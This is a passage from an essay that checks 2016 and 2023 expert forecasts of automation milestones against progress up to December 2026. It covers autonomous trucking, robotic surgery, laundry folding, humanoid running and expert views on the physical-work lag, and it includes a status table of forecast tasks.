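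It is too early to say whether autonomous trucks drive better than people. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts Aurora's total at 440,000 miles by June, which a long-haul driver covering roughly 100,000 miles a year would take between four and five years to drive. Fatal truck crashes in the United States happen only once or twice in every hundred million truck miles, so 440,000 miles is far too few to show which driver is safer.

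It also hasn't been shown that the trucks are cheaper. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* reports that Aurora's revenue doubled to $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 while its loss grew to $270 million. Much of that loss comes from development spending, so it doesn't indicate what a mile will cost once there are many trucks. Hirschbach Motor Lines, a large carrier, has agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system, which suggests that at least one customer expects them to pay off.

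Truckers also do more than drive on the interstate. They back into cramped loading docks, check that loads are secure and deal with burst tires. Developers have left most of this for later, and FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) mentions that Kodiak's founder is prioritizing highways. The 2016 forecast of 2027 now looks a little early for the whole occupation, and the 2023 forecast of about 2035 looks reasonable.

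### Surgery, housework and running

The automation of surgery is much less advanced. *SRT-H* (2025), by Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, describes a robot that learned from videos of surgeons and carried out one phase of a gallbladder removal, placing clips on a duct and an artery and cutting between the clips. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders the team tried, with no surgeon guiding its movements, but was slower than a surgeon.

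The robot worked on gallbladders that had already been removed from the pigs, so the tissue did not bleed or move with breathing. The robot also did not have to talk to a worried family or decide whether to operate. The result is impressive, but it covers a narrow part of one operation and gives no reason to think that the forecast for surgeons, sometime after 2053, is too early or too late.

When Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 forecasts, soon after ChatGPT's release, AI could write high school essays but could not yet fold laundry to the survey's standard. In November 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence reported that a robot using its π*0.6 model had folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The survey also requires the robot to match the speed of a clothing store employee, and the company did not test this. Robots have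 had another year to get faster, so the task may well be feasible by now.

The two construction tasks are further off. Robot arms can assemble small models from simple bricks, but "any LEGO set" includes sets with thousands of parts, some of them flexible. Respondents put wiring a new house in 2040, and no robot seems to have demonstrated the whole job, even slowly. The toolmaker Hilti sells a robot that drills holes in ceilings from a digital plan, but an electrician still has to pull the cable through them.

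Running is the exception. At a half marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing in April 2025, the winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later, a robot built by the phone maker Honor ran the same distance in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would cover the survey's 5 kilometers in just under 12 minutes, faster than the human road record of 12 minutes and 49 seconds.

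Retail sales cannot yet be automated either. AI can advise customers at least as well as most shop assistants, but people still have to handle the goods.

### Whether things are arriving in the forecast order

The table lists the items in the order of the 2023 forecasts from Grace and colleagues. "By 2033" means respondents gave the task at least an even chance within ten years.

| Item | Needs a body? | 2023 forecast, 50% chance | Status in December 2026 |
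|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry at a shop employee's speed | yes | by 2033 | folds for hours, speed not shown |
| Assemble any LEGO set | yes | by 2033 | simple models only |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | no | by 2033 | done in 2025 |
| Win a 5 km street race on two legs | yes | by 2033 | as good as done in 2026 |
| Find and patch a security flaw | no | by 2033 | done in 2025 |
| Retail salesperson | partly | 2031 to 2035 | advice yes, handling goods no |
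| Truck driver | yes | about 2035 | some Texas highways, cost not shown |
| Replicate a machine learning study | no | 2035 | probably feasible |
| Work out the equations of a virtual world | no | 2035 | probably feasible |
| Wire a new house | yes | 2040 | no |
| Run a study and write the paper | no | 2042 | nearly or fully feasible |
| Prove and propose publishable theorems | no | 2045 | proves them, choice of theorem unclear |
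| Every task (HLMI) | depends on the reading | 2047 | no |
| Solve a long-standing open problem | no | 2050 | done in 2026 |
| Surgeon | yes | after 2053 | one phase of an operation, on pig tissue |
| AI researcher | no | between surgeon and 2116 | leads a quarter of the work at one company |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | some do | 2116 | no |

The forecasts hardly distinguished between mental and physical work, but AI has advanced faster on mental work. Pairing each of the four physical tasks with each of the three mental tasks that AI has clearly done (the Putnam exam, the security flaw and the open problem) gives twelve pairs. Respondents expected the physical task to come first in nine of them. It came first in only one, because the robot ran its half marathon a few months before AI solved the open problems.

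This count somewhat exaggerates the pattern because it leaves out the mental tasks that AI has not finished. Also, in five of the nine pairs the forecast dates were less than ten years apart, so getting the order wrong was a small mistake. The open problem is the real surprise, because respondents expected AI to solve it at least a decade after any of the physical tasks, and AI solved it before three of the four.

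By early 2022, text generation and coding already seemed to be ahead of the 2016 forecasts, and robotics behind them. The errors were small enough then that Asterisk judged the forecasts as a whole to be "just right". The errors since 2023 are in the same directions but far larger.

The difficulty of automating physical work explains the state of automation in 2026 better than it explains the answers researchers gave in 2023. Electricians' work will probably be automated some years later than mathematicians' work because it is physical.

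That counts against both dates, and more so against the FAOL date. The FAOL forecast depends on which occupations respondents expected to be automated last, and they most often named ones in computing and science. Those now look like poor examples of the hardest work to automate. Full automation might still take until 2116 because plumbing or surgery proves hard to automate, but then many respondents would have been right about the date for the wrong reason.

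The HLMI date has held up better, though partly because it is hard to test. A forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 can't be proved wrong in 2026. Someone who read "every task" as every mental task and answered 2047 probably chose too late a date, since the open problem took three years instead of the forecast 27. For someone who read the words literally, the date now depends on how soon robots can do work like wiring a house, and the mathematical results provide little direct evidence about that. The respondents were wrong about which tasks are hard, and both of their dates relied on that judgment.

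### How long the physical lag might last

Robotics researchers disagree by decades about when machines will match people at manual work. Much of the disagreement is about where robots will get their training data.

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects a short lag. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a median estimate of about five years for robots that can run a household largely on their own. He argues that robots only need to be good enough for people to start using them. Once they are working in homes and warehouses, each robot collects data on its successes and mistakes, the next model is trained on all of that data, and more people want a robot. Levine's company depends on this being true, but its laundry robot is also some evidence for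 it.

His Berkeley colleague Ken Goldberg is less hopeful. In *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025), he points out that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that goes into a large language model. No comparable amount of data exists for robots, because the internet has no record of the movements and forces people use to do things. Goldberg also wants working robots to collect the data, but he thinks engineers must first make them useful by conventional methods, one application at a time.

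How much this matters depends on the number of robots. On the crude assumption that an hour of robot work is worth about as much as an hour of reading, 10,000 robots working day and night would need ten years to close the gap. If the fleet doubled every year, it would take three. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that doubling at about that rate is possible with existing physical technology once AI can do all the mental work, because robots would then build the factories that make more robots. On their view, the early arrival of automated research is a reason to expect physical work to be automated soon after.

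Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, makes the best case for a long delay, because building more robots wouldn't answer his objection. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. They train robots mostly on video, while human dexterity relies on touch, and the skin of a hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors. An electrician feeding cable through a wall can't see the end of it, but she can feel when it snags. A million robots without a good sense of touch would produce a lot of data that lacked this information. Before companies can collect it, somebody has to invent the sensors and make them durable and cheap.

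Trucking gives some idea of how long it takes to automate a job. Paxton writes that the early 2020s left "a graveyard of failed startups", even though the job looked straightforward to automate because it is mostly highway driving on a known route. Google's self-driving car project began in 2009, and its former chief technology officer, Chris Urmson, now runs Aurora. Seventeen years after that project began, Aurora's fleet may reach a couple of hundred trucks. Wiring old houses is harder than highway driving, and automating it has barely begun.

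But for nearly all of those 17 years, people did the research. If AI can soon do most of it, as the figures from Anthropic and METR suggest, AI will also speed up mental work such as designing better tactile sensors. Progress will still have to wait for factories, for parts to wear out in testing, and for robots to practice in real buildings. These delays could plausibly postpone the automation of electricians' work until ten or even twenty years after mental work is automated. For the gap to last sixty or seventy years, touch or some other physical problem would have to remain unsolved despite a research effort far larger than any that people have managed, and Brooks's argument does not go nearly that far.
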